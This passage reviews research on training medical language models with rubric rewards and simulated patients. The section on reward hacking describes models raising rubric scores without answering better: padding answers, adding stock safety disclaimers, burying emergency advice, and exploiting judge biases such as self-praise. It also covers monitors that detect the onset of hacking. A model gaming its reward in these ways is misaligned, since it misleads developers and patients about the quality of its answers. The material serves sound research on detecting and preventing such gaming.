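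#### General criteria for many cases

Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, went further in reusing criteria. They took the physicians' criteria from one HealthBench theme, health data tasks, which covers work such as writing clinical notes and interpreting lab results. A program grouped criteria with similar meanings, and the team tidied the groups by hand to produce 29 general criteria. One is that the response should not invent clinical information the user has not reported.

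A model first picks the criteria relevant to each conversation, 11.5 on average. An answer gains one point for each desirable criterion it meets and loses one for each undesirable criterion it meets. It therefore loses as much for a formatting slip as for an invented test result, a weakness that Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on health data conversations and held out similar conversations for an in-domain test. They treated HealthBench Hard and CSEDB as out-of-domain. CSEDB is a Chinese benchmark of 2,069 clinical scenarios with its own rubrics on safety and effectiveness, which they translated into English. HealthBench Hard is much closer to the training set because its rubrics come from the same physician-led project.

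In the study, training with the general criteria beat three cheaper kinds of rubric on all the tests, including rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt, and it roughly matched the physicians' own case-by-case rubrics on the in-domain test. Selecting the relevant criteria, rather than using all 29 every time, raised Qwen3-8B's score from 5.1 to 34.5 out of 100 on health data tasks, from 0.0 to 10.2 on HealthBench Hard, and from 26.3 to 41.8 on CSEDB.

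These results don't isolate the effect of the reward. During training, the team also put the criteria into the model's instructions, and adding them improved GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4.1 without any training. Some of the improvement in the Qwen models may have come from having the criteria in their instructions.

#### Rubrics modelled on benchmark examples

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, had a model write every rubric but gave it physicians' rubrics to imitate. They took 2,082 consultations from the data used for DoctorAgent-RL, the model that had done poorly on hospital cases, and cut each one off before a doctor's reply. The reward doesn't depend on that reply, so a bad one does less harm here than in supervised fine-tuning.

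For each conversation, a search program looked for similar ones among the 4,000 HealthBench conversations outside HealthBench Hard. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, received the three closest conversations with their full rubrics, plus 15 other relevant criteria. It was told not to copy, and it wrote about a dozen new criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 7.0 on HealthBench Hard before this training and 27.5 after it. The score rose to 33.6 with about 8,000 conversations and to 37.3 with 28,000. For example, in one test case a user reports severe mood swings every day, a month after giving birth. The untrained model reassures her, while the trained one also tells her to contact emergency services if she has thoughts of harming herself or others, and to see the doctor who prescribes for her. Each piece of advice is worth 10 points, and most doctors would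 presumably want both in the reply.

Scores depended a good deal on which model wrote the rubrics. In a smaller comparison with a different judge, the model scored 8.1 before training. Training with DeepSeek-R1's rubrics raised its score to 20.2, but training with GPT-5-Chat's raised it only to 12.3. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-5-Chat avoided listing dangerous mistakes, such as recommending an anti-inflammatory painkiller to a patient who may have internal bleeding. Its rubrics therefore contained few useful penalties.

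### Does ORBIT overfit HealthBench?

Lyu and colleagues object to this last design, arguing that rubrics derived from benchmark examples can overfit the benchmark and generalise poorly to other clinical situations.

The objection holds even if ORBIT used no test cases. Wang and colleagues kept HealthBench Hard out of the examples and found few near-duplicates of its conversations in the rest of the benchmark. But many of its grading criteria closely resemble criteria in the rest. A model could learn what HealthBench's physicians tend to reward, and lose part of its gain when other doctors write the criteria. Wang and colleagues largely accept this, describing their result as generalisation to new prompts "within a common rubric framework".

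Their test outside medicine doesn't answer the objection. ORBIT training raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.0 to 82.9 on the harder half of InfoBench, which measures how well a model follows instructions. But this was a separate training run, not a test of the medical model, and the examples for its rubrics came from InfoBench's easier half. The run repeats the design that Lyu and colleagues criticise. The starting model also had a lot of room to improve because it had not yet learned to follow instructions.

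A more informative experiment varied whether the rubrics were modelled on HealthBench examples. After 200 training steps, the model scored 17.9 on HealthBench Hard when they were, and 10.7 when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the rubrics without examples. The untrained model scored 7.2 with the same judge, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on the examples.

The examples may have helped by making the criteria more specific, which would make that result less worrying for ORBIT. Without them, DeepSeek-R1 repeated stock phrases from case to case, such as asking about the duration of symptoms. After 140 steps, the model scored 15.6 with examples that several models had written and filtered together, and 15.3 with HealthBench's examples. If the main benefit had been familiarity with HealthBench's marking, its examples should have produced a clearly higher score. The model-written examples cost roughly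 80 times as much, so Wang and colleagues don't recommend them where physicians' examples exist.

A comparison between the two projects points the other way. ORBIT reached 27.5 on HealthBench Hard with 2,082 conversations, while ClinAlign used 23,906 questions to bring a model of the same name to 27.2. One would expect this if benchmark examples gave an advantage specific to the benchmark. However, the projects differed in many other ways, including the score each measured for the untrained model (7.0 and 5.2).

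Health-SCORE also derived its criteria from HealthBench, and its models still did better on CSEDB than models trained with the alternative rubrics. Criteria derived from a benchmark can evidently be useful elsewhere, at least when they are general. ClinAlign is also less independent of HealthBench than the objection implies. Three of the four headings for its principles (urgency, uncertainty and user expertise) closely match HealthBench themes.

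This evidence makes it reasonable to suspect that ORBIT overfits, but doesn't prove it. The published scores for its medical model come from HealthBench, so they can't show whether it does. Testing the same model on LLMEval-Med or CSEDB, before and after training, would be a simple way to find out.

### How far the gains reach

ORBIT and ClinAlign each score the same model on the same test before and after training, so their comparisons are fairly clean. ORBIT's gain also held under a different judge. Qwen3-30B-A3B marked the answers during training, and GPT-4.1 marked the final test. The two judges agreed only moderately on a sample of cases, with a kappa of 0.415 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so the model had learned more than the quirks of its training judge.

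Still, replacing one model judge with another is a small change. Lyu and colleagues found that their training judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict as GPT-4.1 on 87.6% of criteria, and GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other. In ClinAlign, physicians helped set the model's goals, but a model judge graded its HealthBench answers. Such a judge can confirm that an answer mentions an emergency department, but it would miss a harmful sentence that no criterion covers.

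The results therefore belong to the first two levels of transfer. *Rubrics as Rewards* and the health data test in *Health-SCORE* show the first level, gains on new cases from the same source. CSEDB and ClinAlign's tests are evidence for the second level, gains on other benchmarks. ORBIT falls between the two because its training conversations came from a different source than its test, while its marking scheme came from the same source. None of these scores shows that clinicians reading the answers blind would prefer them, or that patients would be better off.

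The rubrics also score only one reply at a time. Answer D received its points before Wendi could say which pill she takes, so a model must be trained on whole consultations to learn to use what she says.

ORBIT's gain also calls for caution because it was uneven. With 2,082 conversations, its HealthBench Hard score rose from 0.8 to 38.1 for completeness and from 24.1 to 31.8 for accuracy, but fell from 57.5 to 45.3 for communication quality. Its answers grew much longer during training. Wang and colleagues argue that missing a warning sign is worse than being wordy. That is surely right for a patient like Wendi, as long as she reads far enough to find the instruction to go to hospital.

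## How models raise rubric scores without answering better

ORBIT's answers became longer, more complete and harder to read, so a model might gain points on a rubric without becoming more useful. Training that raises a score but doesn't improve, or even worsens, what the score is meant to measure is usually called *reward hacking*. Despite the name, it doesn't require intent, because RL makes whatever scored well more probable, even if it scored well by mistake.

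In medical rubric training, scores can rise without better answers because of faults in the judge or the rubric. Sometimes the judge gives an answer credit for something it doesn't contain. Other times the judge applies every criterion correctly, but the rubric omits or underweights something important. A better judge reduces false credit but doesn't correct the rubric.

### Credit for things the answer doesn't contain

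*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who has had a stent fitted and asks how often to come back for check-ups, and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer mentions that recommendations vary from place to place. It doesn't ask where the patient lives or suggest a schedule, but the judge still marks the criterion as met.

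To test how easily this happens, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever a criterion required, leaving the general remarks. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general remarks instead, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate only a little more than deleting the general remarks did. The test used only criteria that a judge had already credited, in answers that still read as relevant, so these are not general error rates, though training produces more and more answers of this sort.

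*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, tracks the problem through training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts with rubrics from RubricHub. One run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the model's answers to 300 test prompts. The panel had no influence on training.

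From these marks they calculated an *exploitation rate*:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge passes it now but failed it 25 steps earlier. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and every panel member rejects criteria worth 8 of those points, the rate is 40%. Counting only unanimous rejections keeps the estimate low.

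The rate rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the rise under GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, probably happened because real gains ran out. The panel's score for the model trained with that judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stopped improving, so more of any new credit had to come from errors. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model showed much the same rise, so greater size did not prevent it.

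HealthBench scores followed the same pattern as the panel's. The untrained model scored 21.4 out of 100 on a sample of 1,000 conversations. Trained with the weaker judge, it reached 29.3 at step 200 but fell to 27.7 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at a quarter of the earlier gain, though it is about a fifth by the scores they report. Trained with the stronger judge, the model reached 31.9 at step 350 and was still at 31.6 at step 450. The weaker judge's reward kept rising almost to the end, so a developer who looked only at that reward would have had no reason to stop at step 200.

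Before training, the two judges had agreed with medical experts similarly well. On a measure that weights passes and fails equally, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2. But that comparison used ordinary answers, while RL steadily favours answers that the judge mistakenly scores too high. Good agreement before training is therefore weak evidence that a judge will stay accurate during it.

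Mahmoud and colleagues had models sort 53,447 wrongly credited rubric criteria from medicine and science into three types. The examples below illustrate the types with the case of Wendi, the patient whose blood pressure pill has made her lips swell.

| Judging error | Share of errors | What the criterion requires | What the answer does instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Tells her to stop the pill and go to an emergency department | Only tells her to stop the pill |
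| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Explains that the swelling could reach her airway | Sends her to hospital without saying why |
| Accepting something related | 29.4% | Asks for the name of the pill | Remarks that some blood pressure pills cause swelling |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. A stronger judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

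Judges may also favor features that have nothing to do with the rubric. These biases are hard to separate in ordinary training, so in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced them deliberately. One judge marked each answer against the rubric. A second added 0.5 to the reward whenever the answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise.

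Training Qwen3-4B this way on HealthBench data raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus, but only to 44.4 when certain words earned a bonus and to 43.2 when phrases of blessing did. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, well below where it started.

The model began to exploit the blessings at about step 68 and the chosen words at about step 91, but self-praise only at about step 460. Early in training, self-praise had appeared mostly in poor answers, while the other two features were about as common in good answers as in poor ones. This fits the way GRPO rewards every word of a high-scoring answer. The self-praise bias was the most damaging, but a developer who stopped training at step 400 would have seen little sign of it. These results come from six runs with one small model, however, and real judges have many biases at once.

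### Rubrics that leave out what matters

Even the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, beat the base model only when the evaluators used the rubric. A panel of three models preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the base model's on 78.4% without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the panel rated the trained model higher for completeness (5.63 against 4.56) but lower for factual correctness (4.00 against 4.85), conciseness (2.80 against 5.71) and overall quality (3.89 against 4.91). Its answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

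Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the balance of criteria in the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carry 90.2% of the weight, while those that require it to avoid errors or unwanted content carry only 8.6%. A rubric writer can easily list facts an answer should mention, but can't list every way it might be wrong, confusing or too long. The largest improvement was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. The share of these criteria met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because the experiment did not vary the balance of the rubrics.

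HealthBench, the field's most widely used benchmark, is less lopsided, with 22.5% of its weight on avoiding errors and unwanted content. On its conversations, the trained model's score rose from 21.2 to 30.8, but the panel of three strong models, judging without the rubric, rated the overall quality of its answers slightly lower, at 4.41, down from 4.64.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows the same split within HealthBench. The team calls the ordinary HealthBench score *coverage*, because each conversation's rubric lists the many things its answer should contain. They measure *appropriateness* with the HealthBench Consensus criteria, which cover broader questions, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Training used RubricHub's medical rubrics instead of either set of HealthBench criteria. One model judged answers during training, and a different one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro,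 graded both tests.

Averaged over three runs, Qwen3-4B's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 and its answers became almost four times as long. In one test conversation, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria. One requires any emergency referral to be clear and direct enough that it doesn't distract the user from seeking care. The other requires the model either to get the information it needs to judge the urgency or to say what to do in each likely situation.

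#### Why adding up points can favour the worse answer

The team blames marking criteria separately and adding up the points. Suppose Wendi's rubric gives 5 points for telling her to go to an emergency department and 1 point for each of ten easy criteria, such as mentioning cold compresses or suggesting a symptom diary. An answer that gives the emergency advice and meets two easy criteria scores 7/15. An answer that omits the emergency advice but meets nine easy criteria scores 9/15, so training favours it.

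The proposed solution groups related criteria and gives credit only when the answer meets every criterion in a group. Here, the criterion on hospital advice could be grouped with two easy criteria about the danger to her airway, in a group worth 7 points. The other eight easy criteria would form a group worth 8 points.

| Answer | Points added up | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Sends her to hospital and meets both airway criteria | 7/15 | 7/15 |
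| No hospital; meets both airway criteria and seven of the other eight | 9/15 | 0 |
| No hospital; meets one airway criterion and all of the other eight | 9/15 | 8/15 |

Grouping correctly ranks the answer in the middle row last. But the answer in the bottom row still scores higher than the one that sends Wendi to hospital, because the groups' points are added together. A model can still make up for a missed decision, though this is harder with grouping because it has to complete a whole group of other criteria.

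The team found the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measuring how the ordinary reward changed, on a scale of 100. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the effect of rewording the answer.

### Length, the judge and other explanations

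*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested several other explanations. All the models below started as Qwen3-4B, and results for the trained ones are averages of three runs.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Added up, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
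| Added up, with critical criteria worth three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Added up, with a weak KL penalty | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| Added up, with a strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Grouped and rewritten, with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, so cutting a bloated answer nearly in half is not enough to make it much more appropriate. The team's conclusion that length is not the cause is a little too strong, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and the experiment did not include a version that kept the original length while continuing to learn from the rubrics.

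A *KL penalty* lowers the reward as the model's word probabilities move away from their values before training. A weak penalty reduced coverage without restoring appropriateness. A strong penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the model from changing much.

Appropriateness also fell when other models judged the answers, but by different amounts. It fell from 33.7 before training to 14.4 after with GPT-5.6-luna as the judge, and from 78.0 to 69.8 with a judge from the same family as the training judge. When judges compared answers directly without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer 65.7% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 93.6% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgments also agree with physicians' almost as well as physicians' agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on HealthBench's own measure), although it does worse on complex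 answers. Only models judged the loss of appropriateness, since the study did not ask physicians to read the trained models' answers.

The reweighting result fits the team's explanation less well. In Wendi's example, tripling the value of the hospital advice would solve the problem, because the answer with it would earn 17/25 and the answer without it 9/25. But in the experiment, tripling the weight of critical criteria made no difference. Missed decisions therefore probably account for only part of the fall.

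Much of the rest may come from decisions buried in the response. In one of the study's examples, the instruction to call 911 appears only after 2,165 characters. For the trained models, about 45% of the consensus criteria were passed by the training judge's sister model but failed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 27.5% for the untrained model. A lenient judge gives credit for an instruction wherever it appears, and the rubric has no criterion against burying it, so the two faults reinforce each other.

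The questions themselves weren't the cause either. Supervised fine-tuning on RubricHub's example answers raised appropriateness to 66.3 and raised the HealthBench score about as much as the best RL method did, so a model can evidently improve on both measures at once.

### What the remedies achieve

#### Grouped criteria and failure clauses

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The team's full method also rewrites each group as a short description ending in a *failure clause*, which names something that cancels the credit for the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. With the full method, appropriateness reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

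The team replies that the untrained model scores well on appropriateness because it gives cautious answers that miss most of what the rubrics require. This has some merit, because a brief, careful answer can satisfy broad criteria and still leave out what a patient needs. But the grouped model also misses most of the requirements, with a coverage score of 35.0. It gained 8.4 points of coverage but lost 17.3 points of appropriateness, and the fine-tuned model shows that this trade-off was avoidable. Judges without a rubric disagreed about whether the grouped model was better than the untrained one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the grouped model in about two-thirds of the comparisons it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

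Failure clauses change the incentives. Before training, adding a needless high-risk test to an answer left the ordinary reward almost unchanged (+0.3 points) but lowered the full method's reward by 5.8 points. Deleting the key advice lowered the full method's reward by only 2.2 points, perhaps because many of the answers had already failed the relevant group. In training, however, the clauses made little difference. Removing most of them lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a small change given the variation between runs.

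A simpler method worked just as well in medicine. The judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10, and the model reached 36.7 without grouping or rewriting. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that a single mark worked better than a weighted sum.

Adding one general criterion, weighted the same as an average group, helped more. It requires the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With it, the grouped model reached 43.1 for appropriateness and lost no coverage. The team doesn't count the criterion as part of its method because it nearly matches what the test measures. That is a fair reason not to claim credit for the higher score, but a developer who wants appropriate answers still has good reason to use the criterion.

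#### Making unnecessary sentences costly

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, obtained a larger improvement by charging for padding directly. Their judge checks whether each sentence is factually correct and helps to meet a criterion that other sentences haven't already covered. *Precision* is the share of sentences that pass both checks, and *recall* is the usual share of rubric points earned. The reward combines them:

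reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose five of an answer's ten sentences pass (50% precision) and the answer earns 60% of the rubric's points (60% recall). Its reward is 0.55. The model then adds ten more sentences, of which only one passes, and recall rises to 70%. Precision falls to 30%, so the reward drops to 0.42. Under an ordinary rubric, the longer answer would have scored higher.

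Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts, as Mahmoud and colleagues had. GPT-5.4 then compared the trained model's answers with the base model's, without using a rubric.

| Reward | Recall | Preferred to base model, RubricHub | Preferred to base model, HealthBench | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6 | – | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7 | 3.1% | 7.1% | 9,195 |
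| Rubric plus two criteria against padding and errors | 37.6 | 4.3% | 18.5% | 8,457 |
| Precision and recall combined | 32.5 | 68.0% | 74.1% | 3,533 |

The combined reward kept about three-quarters of the gain in recall, and GPT-5.4 usually chose the resulting answers over the base model's. Telling the judge to penalise padding and errors helped much less, because the many other criteria on the list easily outweighed those two.

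GPT-5.4's instructions favoured concise, correct and relevant answers, which is roughly what the new reward trains the model to give. The model also won most comparisons under differently worded instructions, but no clinician took part. Another weakness is that a sentence counts as necessary only if the rubric covers it. If the person or model that wrote Wendi's rubric left out her airway, a sentence asking about her breathing would count as padding and training would discourage it, whereas an ordinary rubric would only fail to reward it.

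#### Stronger judges

A stronger judge gives less false credit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge also more than halved the loss of overall quality, from 2.26 to 0.95 points on the seven-point scale. The remaining loss is consistent with incomplete rubrics.

Another approach is to make the judge look for evidence. Fan and Yoon have it score each criterion three times, for whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content, and supports what it says. Only the lowest score counts. Their full method, which also rewrites unclear criteria and changes their weights during training, raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy score on HealthBench Hard from 4.2 to 10.3, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 7.2.

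The evidence checks contributed only part of this. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the full method scored 13.0, and removing the checks lowered its score by 1.2 points. Dr. GRPO, a modified version of GRPO, scored 13.3 on the same test without the checks. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small may not be reliable.

#### Length penalties

Every rubric-trained model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lost reward for answers longer than 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), yet answers from the ordinary version still averaged 11,700 characters. A penalty that starts so late leaves plenty of room for padding. Some newer benchmarks adjust scores for length, which at least reduces how much padding can raise a test score.

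Rubric training can also shorten answers. When Yang and colleagues trained models with their general health criteria, the average answer shrank from 683 tokens to 364, and training with physicians' case-by-case criteria shortened it to 425. HealthBench's penalties for unwanted content may partly explain the contrast with RubricHub. Yang and colleagues caution that a model can still take shortcuts in a short answer. It can also praise itself or miss an emergency in a few words.

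#### Stopping early

Stopping training early prevents the damage only if the developer notices the problem in time. In a repeat of the main experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. A developer would have had to stop almost immediately, and would have needed criteria not used in training to detect the decline.

Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for the start of reward hacking by comparing early and late answers in the training logs. It found the start in all six runs where the model exploited a planted bias, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. The agent has not yet been tested on the mixture of biases found in an ordinary judge.

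Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and a program measures how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. The gap narrows as the model learns to answer as if it could see the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the gap was smallest at step 250, about when the panel's score stopped rising. But the panel used the same rubric, so the signal shows when a model has stopped learning to meet the criteria and would not detect a model that meets them in answers too long for a worried parent to use.

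## Reinforcement learning with simulated patients

Developers teach a model to use what a patient tells it by having it question a simulated patient until the consultation ends, then scoring the whole consultation.

### From one answer to a whole consultation

Attempts at a single answer all respond to the same conversation, but attempts at a consultation soon diverge because the patient's replies depend on what the model asks. In one attempt, the model asks Wendi for the name of her pill and learns that she takes lisinopril. In another, it asks about shellfish, learns nothing useful and diagnoses an allergy. The model also has to decide when to stop asking questions, since it may miss the drug if it stops too soon, but going on too long delays treatment for a woman whose lips are swelling.

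For ResidencyRL, Liévin and colleagues used GRPO much as other developers use it for single answers, except that each attempt is a whole consultation, scored once at the end. This assigns credit even more crudely than within one answer. In Wendi's consultation, asking whether she smokes earns the same credit as asking the question that uncovers the lisinopril.

A simulated patient comes with a case file containing the true diagnosis and the facts the patient holds back, so the judge can check whether the model found them. The judge still grades only what the model said and wrote, because the simulation doesn't include what happens to the patient after treatment.

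### Building the cases

ResidencyRL's training set has 57,453 cases. Of these, 49,870 are ordinary telehealth consultations, 5,000 test history-taking, and 2,583 are "adversarial" cases in which the patient makes safe care difficult.

For each case, a program draws the patient's age, ethnicity, location and personality from distributions, many of them based on US statistics. It also sets how much effort the patient puts into the conversation, from one-word replies to full accounts, and picks one of 81 reasons for the visit, such as back pain or a prescription refill. Gemini 3.1 Pro then writes the medical history, the list of medicines, the true diagnosis and a ranked list of alternatives. It takes the symptoms from DDXPlus, a public dataset for automatic diagnosis. The cases range in difficulty from textbook presentations to patients who give unreliable histories and have rare diseases that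 look harmless.

A further check looks for impossible diagnoses and dangerous drug combinations, corrects small errors and discards cases with serious ones. This check also relies on Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgment, so it could miss a medical mistake that the model tends to make when writing cases. A final filter removes near-duplicates.

In each history-taking case, the diagnosis depends on one fact that the patient won't volunteer. A patient with tendon pain may mention "antibiotics" without saying that the drug was a fluoroquinolone, or a patient with a fever may leave out a trip to a country with malaria. The case file records the question that should bring out the fact, along with the likely diagnoses before and after the doctor learns it. In the adversarial cases, patients may play down the symptoms of a heart attack, hide abuse, or try to talk the model into something unsafe.

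Google didn't use the three kinds of cases in proportion to how many there were of each. History-taking cases made up 15% of the training mixture and adversarial cases only 2%.

### Patients who hold things back

Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model that Google was training, also played the patients. Under its instructions, the patient should volunteer the main complaint but give background, such as past illnesses and drug names, only in reply to a direct question. A patient who knows little medicine might call a drug "the little white heart pill". Replies stay under about 50 words, and if the doctor asks several questions at once, the patient should answer only the first. The patient simulator checks each draft reply for eleven faults, including being too cooperative and showing knowledge the patient wouldn't have. It has no access to the doctor's notes or the marking scheme, so it can't accidentally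 confirm the doctor's guesses.

Adversarial patients get extra instructions at one of three levels of difficulty. For example, a patient concealing an emergency blames the symptoms on something harmless and resists going to hospital. At the lowest level, the patient drops the deception after one direct question, while at the highest, the patient keeps it up for several turns and the model has to keep probing.

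### The reward and its penalties

When the conversation ends, the model submits a level of urgency, a diagnosis with alternatives, a management plan and a clinical note. Gemini 3.1 Pro then marks the transcript and documents on 26 scales, most of them from 1 to 5, with a separate request for each topic. A program converts the marks to values between 0 and 1 and averages them into six scores:

reward = 3 × (2D + 3M + H + C + N + S) / 9 − penalties

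D is the score for diagnosis, M for management, H for history-taking, C for communication, N for the clinical note and S for conversational style. History-taking has a ninth of the weight, while diagnosis and management together have five-ninths. The model is therefore rewarded little merely for asking a question, and more when the answer leads to a better diagnosis and management plan.

Penalties can remove up to 3 points, enough to cancel the score for a perfect consultation. The model loses 2 points for inventing clinical information and 3 for recommending something harmful. In adversarial cases, it also loses 3 points for missing a red flag (a sign of possible serious illness) or for under-triage (assigning less urgent care than the patient needs). The penalty for long consultations is 0.1 points at 30 turns and rises to 1 point at 40. Liévin and colleagues explain that without this penalty,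 the model works through an exhaustive list of symptoms.

Here is how three versions of Wendi's consultation might score, with illustrative marks:

| Consultation | Diagnosis | Management | Each of the other four | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the lisinopril | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.42 |
| Never asks the drug's name and diagnoses an allergy | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.67 |
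| Diagnoses an allergy and invents a list of medicines | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2 | −0.33 |

The model loses 0.75 points for the missed question and 2 for the invented list, so training discourages making things up far more strongly than it encourages thoroughness. But because of the 3-point cap, a model that has already recommended something harmful loses nothing more by also inventing a history.

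The model loses another 2 points if it reveals its management plan to the patient during the conversation. This makes sense for a service in which a clinician reviews each case before the patient gets advice. In the printed transcript, the model ends by telling Wendi that a provider will be with her shortly, and the instruction to go to an emergency department appears only in the documents. If a model that behaved this way were used without a clinician, she would be left waiting without being told to go to an emergency department.

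During training, the median consultation grew from about 18 turns to 23. History-taking improved fastest, mostly in the first 75 steps, while communication was still improving slowly at the end.

### Results on new cases from the same source

Liévin and colleagues compared the trained model with the original Gemini 3.5 Flash on 200 new ordinary cases and 200 new adversarial ones. A diagnosis counts as good in the table below if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5.

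| Measure | Gemini 3.5 Flash | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis, ordinary cases | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| Good diagnosis, adversarial cases | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a critical question, adversarial | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a red flag, adversarial | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Took a harmful action, adversarial | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Under-triaged the patient, adversarial | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Diagnosis improved more on the adversarial cases, although they were only 2% of the training mixture. The model may have learned from the ordinary and history-taking cases to ask more questions, and that habit probably matters most when a patient is hiding something. The base model was weakest at asking about patients' work, home life and habits. After training, the score for this on ordinary cases doubled from 1.31 to 2.64 out of 5, which is still below the rubric's level for covering the basics.

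A model that misses a red flag in nearly a third of difficult cases is still some way from safe. Under-triage didn't improve at all, perhaps because the model was penalized for it too rarely in training to learn much, even though the penalty was large. The penalty applied only to adversarial cases, and the base model under-triaged about 4% of those. If the rate was similar during training, fewer than one training consultation in a thousand would have incurred the penalty.

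Liévin and colleagues also tried putting five of the best consultations from the RL run into the base model's prompt instead of training it. On a scale from 0 to 1, its history-taking score on ordinary cases rose from 0.40 to 0.52, compared with 0.62 after training. Its consultations were also longer than the trained model's, at 22.3 turns against 19.9, so the trained model got more from fewer questions. The researchers did not include a model trained by RL on single replies with the same cases and judge in the comparison, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from scoring whole consultations rather than from further medical RL of any kind.

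### Results on other benchmarks

The next table covers the second level of transfer. AMIE's multi-visit test has 120 simulated patients, with three visits each. AgentClinic is a benchmark in which the model questions a simulated patient and names a diagnosis. Its two sets come from exam questions and MIMIC-IV hospital records, respectively. The oncology row gives the share of cases in which each model scored higher, and the rest were ties.

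| Test | Patient and marking | Gemini 3.5 Flash | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-visit, management reasoning | Simulated patient, Gemini judge | 80.1% | 88.4% |
| Multi-visit, communication | Simulated patient, Gemini judge | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| Multi-visit, diagnosis and management | Simulated patient, Gemini judge | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| Oncology, overall (300 cases) | Adapted training patient, Gemini judge | 18.6% | 42.9% |
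| AgentClinic, exam cases (215) | Benchmark's own design | 81.4% | 85.6% |
| AgentClinic, hospital cases (200) | Benchmark's own design | 53.5% | 60.0% |
| CRAFT-MD, after questioning the patient | Benchmark's own design | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| CRAFT-MD, from the full written case | Benchmark's own design | 81.3% | 84.5% |

On the multi-visit test, the trained model scored higher in all six categories, but the difference in diagnosis and management could be due to chance (p = 0.213). Its advantage was largest in communication and in reasoning about how to monitor and adjust treatment. The advantage persisted across all three visits, although the model was trained only on single visits.

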